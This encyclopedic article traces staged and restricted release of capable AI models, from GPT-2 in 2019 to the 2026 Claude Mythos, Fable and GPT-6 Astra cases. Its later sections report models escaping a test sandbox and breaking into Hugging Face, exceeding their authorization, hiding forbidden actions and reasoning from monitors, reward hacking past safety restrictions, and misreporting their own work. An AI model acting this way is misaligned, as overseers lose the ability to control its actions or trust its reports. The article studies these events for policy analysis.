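# Staged and Restricted Release of Highly Capable AI Models, and Sudden Withdrawal by Government Order

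## What staged release is and where the practice came from

Staged release means giving more users access to an AI model, or making more of its abilities available, in steps, with a decision before each new step. Restricted release means offering a model only to users whom the developer or a government has approved. Both differ from general availability, the usual arrangement for commercial AI, in which any customer who accepts the ordinary terms can use the model. Developers often combine staged and restricted release by starting with a few approved organisations, watching what happens, and then approving more organisations or making a version with stronger safeguards generally available.

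The best-known early trial came in 2019, when OpenAI, which later made ChatGPT, published its text generator GPT-2 in four stages. The practice became a matter of national policy in 2026, after some models grew so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that their makers would not sell them openly. In April, Anthropic, the US developer of the Claude models, offered its new Claude Mythos Preview only to organisations it had chosen, and stated in *Project Glasswing* (2026) that it had no plan to make the model generally available. In June, Anthropic put Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class with safeguards, on general sale. Three days later, a US government order led the company to switch it off.

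### The basic terms

An access tier is a class of users with its own admission rules, permitted uses and safeguards. For example, Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 share one underlying model but have different safeguards, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use*. Fable 5 was available to everyone, while Mythos 5 had some safeguards lifted and was available only to a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers.

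Uplift is how much a model adds to what a user could do with tools already available. A new model that finds a software flaw gives an attacker little uplift if an older model already on sale to the public can find the same flaw, however serious it is. A model's uplift therefore shrinks as competitors catch up, even if the model doesn't change.

A safety classifier is a separate, smaller AI system that checks requests or answers and blocks those it judges dangerous. When a classifier blocks a request to Fable 5, the request goes to a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, in a process called fallback. Classifiers block some harmless requests (false positives) and miss some dangerous ones. A jailbreak is a way of prompting that gets past a model's safeguards. A universal jailbreak unlocks a whole class of harmful behaviour, while a narrow one unlocks only a specific behaviour. Anthropic's *Redeploying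 Fable 5* (2026) says it is probably impossible to make a model fully resistant to jailbreaks. A developer who accepts this must expect to repair safeguards after release, which is possible only if the developer still controls the model.

### Why a company can recall a served model

A trained model is a large file of numbers, called weights. If a developer publishes the file, anyone with enough computing power can run the model. The developer can instead keep the file on its own servers and let customers send requests through a web page or an application programming interface (API), through which one program calls another.

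*Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) developed the theory of the second arrangement and gave it its name. It treats a model as both information and a tool. A developer who publishes the weights hands over both, while one who serves the model keeps the information and lets people use the tool within limits the developer sets.

He divides the controls into use controls, which govern who may use the system and for what, and modification and reproduction controls, which stop users from altering or copying the system to escape the use controls. Use controls are weak on their own, because someone who holds the weights can retrain the model to remove its safeguards. Both kinds are practical when the model runs on a company's servers. The company can require a login, set different rules for different users, cap the number of requests, monitor traffic for abuse and close the accounts of people who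 break the rules. It can also withdraw an ability that turns out to be harmful.

Publishing a model rules out nearly all of this. The developer cannot take the file back, and the people who receive it can pass it on. Holding back part of the release does not help much either, as Shevlane shows with DialoGPT, a chatbot from Microsoft. Its makers worried about offensive output, so they published the model without the last piece of code it needed to produce text. The chatbot did not work without that code, but some users found a substitute online and then had full use of it. He argues that a partial release of this sort of know-how cannot give users enough for the good uses but too little for the bad ones.

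When a developer can recall a model, the people who rely on it can lose access. Anthropic could shut off Fable 5 for all its users in June 2026 because the model ran on servers that Anthropic and its cloud partners controlled. If thousands of people had already downloaded the weights, no order to the company could have shut the model off for everyone.

### GPT-2, February to November 2019

On 14 February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model trained to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of internet text. It could continue a prompt coherently for a page or more, though not on every attempt. *Better language models and their implications* (2019) listed the misuses OpenAI feared: misleading news articles, impersonation of other people online, automated abuse or fakery on social media, and spam and phishing. OpenAI published only the smallest version and withheld the larger ones, the training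 data and the training code. It called the decision an experiment and said it was not sure the decision was right. It knew that other researchers could rebuild the model, but wanted to limit how many did so at first and to gain time for a discussion.

The smallest version had 124 million parameters (the numbers that make up the weights). A version with 355 million followed in May and one with 774 million in August. OpenAI released the full model, with 1.5 billion, on 5 November, the day The Next Web published *Remember that scary AI text-generator that was too dangerous to release* (2019). OpenAI's first posts gave slightly lower counts for the three smaller versions, so some accounts give 117, 345 and 762 million.

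Staged release had a narrower meaning in May 2019, when OpenAI defined it as the gradual release of a family of models over time. OpenAI released each model outright to the public, moving from weaker models to stronger ones. It also gave four research institutions early access to the larger versions for non-commercial study.

*Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) describes what OpenAI did between the stages of GPT-2's release. OpenAI sorted possible abusers into three groups: people with little skill, people able to program a malicious product such as a spam tool, and well-funded groups such as state-sponsored ones. It then monitored public forums with a history of spreading disinformation or organising hate movements. It found talk of misuse and a few explicit plans, but no clear sharing of malicious code. OpenAI attributed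 the talk, which had declined by mid-May, to press coverage of GPT-2's announcement. It acknowledged that watching forums reveals little about states or sophisticated criminals.

In the August post releasing the 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2, OpenAI reported a study by its research partners at Cornell in which 72% of one group of readers judged the model's news articles credible, against 83% for real New York Times articles. A person had selected the GPT-2 samples, as a propagandist would. OpenAI wrote that results like these made it more cautious about releasing language models. In November it reported Cornell's credibility scores for three sizes of the model, which were 6.07, 6.72 and 6.91 out of ten, from smallest to largest. OpenAI counted the small increase between the two larger models as a reason to release the largest.

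Other results gave reasons for caution. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies retrained GPT-2 on extremist writing and used it to generate propaganda for four ideologies. OpenAI's detector caught about 95% of the full model's output, but the company had said in August that a working system would probably need 99.9% or better. OpenAI released the full model anyway, partly so that others could work on detection.

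The main factor seems to have been that the restriction was becoming less useful. By August, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and other developers released larger language models that autumn. Solaiman and colleagues accepted that secrecy would no longer work, since motivated people could rebuild the model from what OpenAI had already described. They also proposed comparing the time and expertise a task takes with and without a model, an early version of what later writers call uplift.

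They concluded that staged release had mainly affected abusers of low and middling skill, and that there was minimal evidence of misuse. This may be because the nine months let people prepare, or because GPT-2 was never dangerous enough to need the delay. OpenAI's measurements cannot show which explanation is right. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a US digital-rights group, had complained in February 2019 about the risks of hinting at dangers without giving evidence for them. It took no side on whether withholding the model was correct.

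### From instalments to a range of options

GPT-2's release was not structured access by Shevlane's standard, because each instalment made another set of weights permanently public. Limiting model size was also a crude control, since the smaller versions were worse at everything, including harmless tasks. Shevlane's early example of structured access is GPT-3, which OpenAI offered through an API from 2020. Users needed approval, and OpenAI sorted uses into those it considered generally safe, those it forbade (such as spam) and those it judged case by case (such as writing social media posts).

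Under an arrangement like that, one company decides who gets access. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) proposes giving part of that decision to a neutral "staged release board", which would choose the people and organisations that receive early access. One reason is that an outside auditor who depends on the developer for access may hesitate to publish unflattering results.

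Shevlane addressed the wider objection that structured access concentrates power in the hands of developers. He doubted that publishing models would solve this, because a person who downloads a model can use it freely but has no say over how anyone else uses it. He argued that society can share control over how models are used only by placing access decisions within a larger system of governance, such as one in which governments set standards for what developers offer, in what form and to whom.

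Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, arranged the options on a scale of six levels:

- fully closed, like Google's image generator Imagen at the time
- gradual or staged, like GPT-2
- hosted on the developer's servers behind a simple interface, like the image generator Midjourney
- available through a cloud service or API, like GPT-3
- downloadable, with some components such as the training data held back
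- fully open, like the research model BLOOM.

Staged release fits this scale a little awkwardly because it is a movement between levels, while the other five are fixed levels of access. As a system becomes more open, outsiders can audit and study it more easily, but the developer has a harder time controlling risks. Developers also choose whether to admit everyone or only selected users. Solaiman calls this choice gating, and it applies to hosted, API and downloadable models alike.

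She acknowledged that gating can fail, since approved users can share their passwords or screens, and those who hold weights can send them to others. Stability AI planned to release its image generator Stable Diffusion in stages, first as a hosted service and later as weights, but someone leaked the weights 12 days after the hosted release. She still considered gating useful because it makes sharing harder. In her survey of releases from 2018 to 2022, she also found that large companies closed off their more powerful language models after GPT-2.

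### What is different in 2026

OpenAI withheld GPT-2 because of what it predicted people might do with fluent text, and most of the measurements came later. The 2026 restrictions are based on abilities that developers measured before release. Willison (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*, quotes one such comparison. Anthropic's earlier model Claude Opus 4.6 turned known flaws in the Firefox browser into working attacks twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times on the same exercise. Anthropic was testing its own product, and Willison, an independent software developer, remarks that calling a model too dangerous to release is a great way to build buzz. He still believed the warning, partly because maintainers of the Linux kernel and the widely used tool curl said they were receiving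 large numbers of AI-written bug reports, many of them good.

Some developers also commit in advance, in a safety policy, to add protection if a model reaches a specified level of dangerous ability, called a capability threshold. OpenAI's policy has a "Critical" threshold for cyber abilities.

The role of governments has also changed. In 2019 OpenAI talked to policymakers and testified in Congress, but made the release decisions itself. On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). It directs federal agencies to design a voluntary framework under which developers can give the government access to a powerful model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive it, and can choose those partners together with the government. The order expressly creates no mandatory licensing.

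Practice soon went further than that text. On 26 June, OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 Sol to a small group of partners at the government's request, and said it had told the government who they were. The Next Web (2026), citing Bloomberg, said the government was approving access customer by customer, and called this the first American frontier model to launch under a government-managed access list. OpenAI complied but objected to such a process becoming a "long-term default", Fortune (2026) reported.

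The table lists the year's main events. The September entry comes from AFP's *OpenAI Begins Rollout of New Powerful AI Model GPT-6 Astra* (2026). The entries for 9 and 17 November come from TecAdmin (2026), a technical website that compiled its dates from the vendors' pages. The date of GPT-6 Cyber is unconfirmed.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 7 April | Anthropic announces Claude Mythos Preview, for selected organisations only | Anthropic |
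| 2 June | President Trump signs Executive Order 14409 on advanced AI and security | Federal Register |
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 generally and Claude Mythos 5 to approved users | Anthropic |
| 12 June | The US government issues an export control directive; Anthropic suspends both models for all users | Anthropic |
| 26 June | OpenAI opens a limited preview of GPT-5.6 Sol | Fortune |
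| 1 July | Anthropic restores Fable 5 worldwide; Mythos 5 is back for a set of US organisations | Anthropic |
| 3 September | OpenAI begins rolling out GPT-6 Astra, first to selected customers | AFP |
| 5 November (unconfirmed) | OpenAI releases GPT-6 Cyber | none |
| 9 November | Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 generally and Claude Mythos 5.2 to verified organisations | TecAdmin |
| 17 November | OpenAI releases GPT-6.2 Astra | TecAdmin |

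## Deciding whether a model is too capable for general release

A developer usually decides in four steps whether a model is suitable for general release. It tests the model's abilities in dangerous fields such as hacking and biological weapons, then compares the results with a capability threshold it has set in advance. Next, it estimates how much more the model would help attackers than the tools they already have. Finally, it judges whether its safeguards are good enough for the intended users. The best-known cases of 2026 do not follow this process exactly. Anthropic held back Claude Mythos Preview in April although no threshold required it to, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September after placing it at the highest level of cyber danger in its policy.

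### Thresholds at OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. It deals only with severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars. Each field has two thresholds, High and Critical. A model at High makes existing routes to severe harm significantly more dangerous, and OpenAI must have safeguards ready before deploying it. A model at Critical creates an unprecedented kind of threat and needs safeguards even during development. A group of company leaders recommends what to do, senior management accepts or rejects the advice, and a committee of the board oversees the result.

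The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) effective from 8 July sets thresholds for known chemical and biological weapons (CB-1), novel chemical and biological weapons (CB-2), AI systems that might sabotage high-stakes work, and automated research. None of the four thresholds covers cyberattacks.

| Threshold | What the model can do | Planned response |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High (cyber) | Remove bottlenecks to large-scale hacking, for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets | Safeguards against misuse before outside release; stronger security |
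| OpenAI, Critical (cyber) | Build working attacks on unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack from a general goal | Halt further development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards |
| Anthropic, CB-1 | Significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use weapons capable of catastrophic damage | Classifiers, access controls, testing for jailbreaks, security |
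| Anthropic, CB-2 | Replace the scarce experts a well-funded team would need to develop a novel weapon, with effects like those of COVID-19 or worse | Protections at least as strong, over a wider range of uses |

Anthropic has changed the wording of CB-2 since it assessed Mythos Preview. In April the threshold referred to a model that could "significantly help" moderately resourced teams with expert backing. In its *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview, a report on the model's abilities and risks, Anthropic conceded that many models already met that threshold if one read it literally, because they make such teams more productive in general. It had measured the model against a harder standard, roughly equivalent to constant access to a world-leading expert, and said it would probably rewrite the threshold to match, which it did in May. The new wording is clearer, but a threshold constrains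 a company less if the company can change it after testing models against it.

Anthropic has also changed what happens when a model crosses a threshold. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* recounts that, under the first version of the policy, the company committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place. Since February 2026, Anthropic has separated the measures it plans to take itself from recommendations for the whole industry, which it says it cannot promise to follow alone. It argues that if one developer stops while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace.

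Both companies measure uplift from a fixed year. OpenAI compares a model with the tools available in 2021, and Anthropic uses 2023 for chemical and biological weapons. A fixed baseline keeps the standard from slipping a little with each new model. Comparing a model with that baseline shows how much AI has added to the danger since that year, but a developer deciding on a release also needs to know how much danger the new model would add beyond that from models already on sale.

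### The evidence on Claude Mythos Preview

An exploit is a working attack built on a software flaw, and a zero-day is a flaw that the software's makers do not yet know about. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) gives the original figures for the Firefox comparison that Willison quoted. Claude Mythos Preview produced 181 working exploits, compared with two for Claude Opus 4.6, and gained partial control in 29 more attempts.

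According to the system card, Anthropic gave the model 250 attempts, five for each of 50 groups of crashes that Opus 4.6 had found in Firefox 147. To succeed, the model had to turn a crash into an attack that read a secret and copied it elsewhere, which it did 72% of the time. The two successes for Opus 4.6 came from an earlier run of several hundred attempts, before Anthropic turned the exercise into a formal benchmark, so the ratio of 181 to 2 is approximate.

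The test used Firefox's JavaScript engine without the browser's sandbox, which keeps a web page's code away from the rest of the computer, so a success was only part of a real attack on a Firefox user. Almost every success relied on the same two bugs, which Mozilla had already fixed in the next version. When Anthropic removed those bugs and ran the test again, Mythos Preview still did better than the older models. Overall, it exploited four distinct bugs, while Opus 4.6 exploited one unreliably.

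In another Anthropic test, Carlini and colleagues used roughly a thousand open-source projects with no known flaws left to fix. They ran several models once on each of about 7,000 entry points and graded the worst crash from 1 to 5, where 5 meant complete control of the target. Opus 4.6 and the smaller Claude Sonnet 4.6 each reached level 3 only once, while Mythos Preview reached level 5 on ten fully patched targets. Anthropic engineers without formal security training also asked Mythos Preview to find a way to run code remotely on another machine, and had a complete exploit by morning. This anecdote is relevant to uplift because the engineers presumably could not have written the attack themselves.

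The report's claim of thousands of serious new flaws is harder to assess. Outside contractors reviewed 198 of the model's bug reports and agreed exactly with its severity rating in 89% of cases. Anthropic extrapolated from this to estimate that there were more than a thousand further critical flaws. But Anthropic sends the bugs it rates most severe for review first, so the 198 may not represent the rest.

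Anthropic reports that in one outside group's tests, the model completed a simulated attack on a corporate network that would take an expert more than ten hours. No other leading model had done this. The simulated networks had weak security and often lacked defensive tools. The model failed on a simulation of industrial control systems, and it found no new way out of a properly configured, up-to-date sandbox. The UK AI Security Institute, a government testing body, tested Mythos Preview on a simulated network attack with 32 steps. The model finished it in 3 of 10 attempts in April 2026, and a newer checkpoint (a later saved version of the model) finished it in 6 of 10. Ten attempts per version are too few to measure the improvement precisely.

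Anthropic did not apply OpenAI's scale to the model, but these results seem to put it at High or above. The reported zero-day exploits in every major operating system and browser come close to the definition of Critical, though the model's failure against the patched sandbox is evidence against that rating.

### Why Anthropic held it back

Mythos Preview's system card states that the decision not to make the model generally available "does not stem from" Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. Anthropic concluded that the model had not reached the CB-2 weapons threshold, and thought the risk from novel weapons would have stayed low even with a general release. It found it hard to judge whether the model had reached CB-1, but applied the protections for that threshold anyway. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) names the model's skill at building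 exploits as one of the main reasons for the restriction.

Anthropic gave selected partners access to Mythos Preview first, hoping to get the most important systems repaired before similar models became widely available. More than 99% of the flaws the model had found were still unpatched, and a general release would have let attackers look for the same ones. Carlini and colleagues expect language models to eventually become a standard tool of defence, as fuzzers did. Fuzzers are programs that feed software random input until it breaks, and they did help attackers at first, as security researchers had feared.

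The safeguards for a wider release were also unfinished. Anthropic used classifiers to monitor its partners' traffic but did not block anything, because the partners needed the dangerous abilities for their defensive work. A public release would require blocking most attempts to build exploits, and Anthropic planned to test the new safeguards on a less dangerous model first.

Anthropic made its most consequential release decision of the spring at its own discretion. Its policy had no threshold for cyber risk. Discretion allowed the company to respond to that danger anyway, but no such threshold would have stopped it from releasing the model.

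### When holding back pays

The decision can be put as simple arithmetic. Let h be the harm a developer expects each week if it releases the model. Let r be the share of that harm that attackers could cause anyway with other tools, and b the benefit users forgo for each week the developer waits. Release adds only h(1 − r) of harm a week, so the developer should hold the model back while

h(1 − r) > b.

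Suppose attackers could use the model to do 50 units of harm a week (h = 50), and release would bring 20 units of benefit a week (b = 20). If attackers could do a tenth of that harm with other tools (r = 0.1), release adds 45 units of harm, more than the benefit, and the developer should hold the model back. If rival models would let them do nine tenths of it (r = 0.9), release adds only 5 units, and the developer should release. The added harm equals the benefit at r = 0.6. For GPT-2, r rose during 2019 as other groups replicated the model.

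Opus 4.6 almost never succeeded at writing exploits, which suggests that r was low for Mythos Preview in April, at least for that kind of attack. Anthropic published no estimate of h or b, and any estimate would be mostly guesswork.

The rule leaves out irreversible harm. A developer that releases a model too early can switch it off, but cannot recover stolen data or undo a blackout. Waiting a week loses b, and the developer can still release the following week. This difference favours waiting whenever the developer expects to learn something useful soon.

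The rule also hides uncertainty about h because it uses only the average. Suppose there is a 90% chance that h is 10 and a 10% chance that it is 410. The average is still 50. At r = 0.5 the rule favours holding, since 25 is more than 20, even though there is a 90% chance that release is the better choice. Another round of testing could be worth more than either option, because it might show which value of h is correct.

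The value of h isn't fixed either, since patches and better safeguards reduce it. A restricted release can speed up the patching and preserve part of b, because some users get the model immediately. It is attractive when h is high but defenders can reduce it quickly. If the dangerous flaws would take years to fix, the same head start for defenders helps much less.

### GPT-6 Astra and the Critical threshold

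OpenAI warned in December 2025 that it would plan as though every new model could reach a "High" level of cybersecurity risk, according to Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025). On one capture-the-flag exercise, a contest in which players break into systems to find hidden text, GPT-5 scored 27% in August and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76% in November.

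On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical cyber ability in its upcoming model Astra. It had reached this judgement only the night before, based on internal tests and expert opinion. By 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) was citing preliminary evidence that Astra might meet the threshold. The company tightened the controls on its research systems and, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026), paused its largest planned training run of that kind. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that it was also rewriting the Preparedness Framework.

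On 1 September, OpenAI designated Astra its first model at the Critical cyber level. It began releasing the model two days later but reserved the full cyber abilities for a small group of testers. *Path to Astra* (2026) dates the restart of the paused training run to 28 August. Less than four weeks passed between the first warning and the start of the release.

Under the 2025 framework, OpenAI was to halt further development of a Critical model until it had specified safeguards that met a Critical standard. The framework contained no such standard, so outsiders could not use it to check whether the August measures were enough. The threshold did lead OpenAI to disclose the finding, interrupt some training and restrict the most dangerous abilities. But the company was still working out what a Critical rating required while it decided whether to release the model.

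### When the model's own conduct is the problem

Besides being misused by people, a model can do harm that nobody asked for, such as breaking into a system without permission during an ordinary task. In July 2026, unreleased OpenAI models escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Astra was not among them, according to *OpenAI says Astra may hit critical cyber threshold* (Tarre, 2026).

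This hazard can grow even as a model's behaviour improves. Anthropic said Mythos Preview was the best-behaved model it had released by nearly every measure, but probably also posed the greatest risk from misbehaviour. It rarely misbehaved, but a model this good at hacking can do more damage when it does. For the first time, the company ran a 24-hour review of a model's behaviour before letting its own staff use it widely.

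The hold-or-release rule fits such cases poorly. The term r measures what attackers could do with other tools, and here there is no attacker. Keeping the model from customers does not remove the danger either, because the model can do harm inside the company that built it.

In late September, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, saying the model was not good enough at "staying within scope and authorization" or at telling users what work it had done (Bloomberg, 2026). It released GPT-6.2 Astra instead on 17 November.

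Public reports give few details about what changed in between. OpenAI had paused training of its most capable systems and resumed only after cutting off their internet access. That makes training safer but does not show that the finished model respects its limits. Exame (2026), a Brazilian business magazine, reported that OpenAI said it needed the extra time to meet its safety criteria. OpenAI also said that GPT-6.2 Astra follows users' directions more closely when producing slides, documents and spreadsheets, but this does not show that it stays out of systems it has no permission to enter. Neither Bloomberg nor Exame gives a figure comparing how often the two versions exceeded their authority, so readers can see that OpenAI's view changed but have little basis for judging whether the problem is fixed.

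### The November 2026 debate on never releasing

A week after that release, Mills (2026) reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that many employees of the two companies no longer believed some internal models could be released safely. She cited more than two dozen unnamed sources familiar with the internal debates. They described models that were far more powerful than anything on sale and were difficult, sometimes impossible, to control in tests.

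Developers train these models partly by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many approaches and receives a reward when it passes a test. According to the sources, a more capable model gets better at earning the reward by cheating, including by getting round safety restrictions. Researchers have relied on reading the reasoning a model writes out before it acts, but the sources also say that the most advanced models sometimes hide that reasoning or write a misleading version to satisfy the people checking it.

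Earlier evidence makes this plausible. In April, Anthropic reported rare cases of its models taking clearly forbidden actions and, even more rarely, seeming to conceal them. It also admitted that it had risked overestimating how far it could rely on written reasoning. Axios' *AI models are becoming unknowable* (2026) noted in September that GPT-6 Astra was better than its predecessors at avoiding monitoring. But Mills could not give test results for the unreleased models, and it is unclear from "many" what share of the staff holds this view.

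The insiders disagreed about what to do. Some thought the control problem could be solved, so their argument is for delay. Others wanted the companies to stop training new models. A third idea was to keep the strongest models inside the companies and sell only narrower products based on them, for business, science or mathematics. This would limit customers' use of the models but not the companies' own.

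An Anthropic spokesperson made much the same point to Mills: "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." The company said it might slow down or hold back even at a cost, and that it had delayed the first stage of training for one recent model to improve security. OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Neither company told Mills it would withhold a whole generation of models. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had proposed on 22 November that the industry limit the progress of its most powerful systems until it had reliable ways to control them. The next day, Exame reported, OpenAI began offering a version of another new model, GPT-6.2 Sol, in ChatGPT. Employees told Mills they feared executives would put profit ahead of safety.

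### Whether "too dangerous to release" is marketing

Fortune (2026) reported that sceptics see AI companies' talk of danger as a way of making their products seem all-powerful. In *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, the online teaching company DeepLearning.AI acknowledged that Anthropic's caution might be justified, but found "elements of a publicity stunt" in the announcement and compared it with OpenAI's handling of GPT-2. DeepLearning.AI argued that a company whose model is ahead of its competitors' loses little by waiting, and can build excitement while it prepares a commercial version.

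Anthropic put a model of the same class on general sale two months later. That fits both the sceptics' account and the plan Anthropic had announced in April to offer such models widely once it had suitable safeguards, so the later release does not show whether the sceptics were right.

The technical claims are easier to check than the motives. Anthropic ran most of the tests itself and could not describe the great majority of the flaws while they remained unpatched. It published cryptographic hashes of some of its findings, so when it releases the documents, anyone can confirm that it has not altered them since. Willison checked one of the published claims and found that the makers of the operating system OpenBSD had issued a fix on 25 March for the flaw Anthropic described, and that the surrounding code was 27 years old. The UK AI Security Institute's results are further independent evidence.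 This evidence does not prove that withholding the model was necessary, but it makes it hard to believe that Anthropic invented the danger.

Some insiders have also spoken at a cost to themselves. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September, warning that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) quotes him as saying "This is not a marketing stunt" and that senior people express more fear in private than to the press. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, publicly agreed with him. Their sincerity does not make the forecast right, and a company can still profit from its staff's sincere fears.

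There is less financial evidence. IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn* noted that Anthropic's shares fell below their initial offering price in early trading on the day Mills's story appeared. This counts against the view that alarm reliably raises a company's value, but only weakly, because one morning's trading could have many causes.

A better test is whether a company gives up something it wants. Anthropic was ahead when it withheld Mythos Preview, so it risked little. OpenAI probably gave up more by holding back GPT-6.1 Astra, which delayed an update to its main product for nearly two months while it was competing with Anthropic for business customers. But OpenAI also had commercial reasons to hold that version back, since those customers would not want a model that exceeds its instructions and reports poorly on its own work.

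## Choosing who gets access and on what terms

A developer that keeps a model off general sale must decide who may use it. In 2026 developers used five access tiers, from narrowest to widest: the developer's own staff, government testers, organisations the developer invites, professionals who pass a verification check, and the general public. Developers usually apply more safeguards in the wider tiers because they know less about the users.

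| Tier | Admission rule | Permitted use | Safeguards removed | Monitoring | 2026 example |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal use | The developer's own staff | Testing, research, finding flaws | As the developer decides | The developer's own controls | OpenAI staff search Chrome's code with GPT-5.6-Cyber before its release |
| Government testers | Agreement with the developer | Measuring dangerous abilities | Varies by test | Varies by agreement | The UK AI Security Institute tests Claude Mythos Preview |
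| Named partners | Invitation, plus security requirements | Finding and fixing flaws in important software | Blocking of cyber requests | Classifiers watch traffic without blocking it | Project Glasswing |
| Verified professionals | Application, identity check, evidence of security work | Authorised defence or attack testing, depending on the level | Some or most cyber safeguards | Stored prompts and answers, with some exceptions | Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program; OpenAI's Daybreak |
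| General public | Acceptance of the ordinary terms | Anything the usage policy allows | None | Classifiers check requests and block some | Claude Fable 5.2; GPT-6.2 Astra |

A model can skip tiers, and the tiers overlap. On 6 October Anthropic announced that the members of Project Glasswing, its invited partners, would move into the strictest level of its verification programme. Anthropic mostly gives different users the same models with different safeguards, while OpenAI keeps separate models for its most trusted users.

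### Project Glasswing

Anthropic launched Project Glasswing on 7 April with eleven outside partners: Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, Nvidia and Palo Alto Networks. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also received Claude Mythos Preview. They could use it to scan their own code and open-source code, and to run penetration tests, which are simulated attacks on a system with its owner's permission.

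Anthropic promised up to $100 million in credits for using the model. The credits probably cost Anthropic less than that, since it sets the model's price. After the preview, participants would pay $25 per million tokens (short pieces of text) of input and $125 per million of output. Anthropic also donated $4 million to open-source security, with $2.5 million going to the Alpha-Omega project and the Open Source Security Foundation and $1.5 million to the Apache Software Foundation.

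On 2 June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced that about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries would join, bringing the total to about 200. The new group added industries that the first had largely missed, such as power, water, healthcare and communications. Many of the new members maintain code that other organisations and governments rely on. Anthropic estimated that a major attack on most of its partners could affect more than 100 million people, but did not explain how it made the estimate. Each new member had to meet security requirements before getting access.

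Anthropic declined to name the new members, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026). The Financial Times, relying on one unnamed source, listed countries friendly to the United States, including Australia, France, Germany, India, Japan and South Korea. Glenbrook's *Anthropic Scales Claude Mythos to Critical Infrastructure in 15+ Countries* repeats the list.

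### What the partners found and how much they fixed

Anthropic reported that the partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity by 22 May. Cloudflare, which handles a large share of internet traffic, found 2,000 bugs in its most important systems, 400 of them high or critical. Several partners said they were finding bugs more than ten times as fast as before.

Anthropic did not say how many of these flaws the partners had fixed in total, but it gave some encouraging examples. Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of the browser while testing Mythos Preview, over ten times as many as it had found with Claude Opus 4.6 two versions earlier. One Palo Alto Networks release contained more than five times the usual number of patches. These examples show that well-staffed companies can fix flaws quickly, but Anthropic chose them, and they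 may not be typical.

The record is more complete for open-source software, which Anthropic scanned itself. Openwall (2026), a site that hosts security mailing lists, preserved the totals from May, and Anthropic (2026) published later totals on its dashboard. The last two rows of the table are calculations from those figures.

| Open-source flaws | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
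| Projects affected | 281 | 680 |
| Known to be patched | 97 | 629 |
| Share patched | 6% | 12% |
| Reported, with no known patch | 1,499 | 4,458 |

The share of patched flaws doubled, but the number waiting for a patch tripled. Both figures are inexact because maintainers sometimes fix a flaw without announcing it, and Anthropic may miss some of those patches. The figures also include work by other Claude models, and *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that Anthropic stopped counting many duplicate reports in November. A patch also protects only the users who install it.

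Some of the delay comes before maintainers hear of a flaw. By November, Claude models had reported 37,966 possible flaws. Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of them and confirmed 6,009, but only 1,862 of those reviewed had reached maintainers. Some of the rest were duplicates or already known, and Anthropic says it and the firms lack the capacity to report many others. Anthropic also sent 3,225 findings directly to maintainers without outside review, so some may be false alarms.

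Maintainers, many of them volunteers, are short of time too. Some asked Anthropic to slow down its reports, and Anthropic's *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* sets a policy of pacing them to what maintainers can handle. Daniel Stenberg, who leads the curl project, was already spending hours a day on AI-assisted reports in April, according to a comment that Willison quotes. Serious flaws found by Mythos Preview took two weeks to patch on average.

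Companies repairing their own code moved faster. In three weeks, customers of Claude Security, a scanning tool, patched more than 2,100 flaws using Claude Opus 4.7, a generally available model. This suggests that the number of people available to fix flaws matters at least as much as which model finds them. Early access to a model has little value for a project with nobody free to write patches, and attackers with a similar model may find the same flaw before anyone fixes it.

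### OpenAI's Daybreak programme

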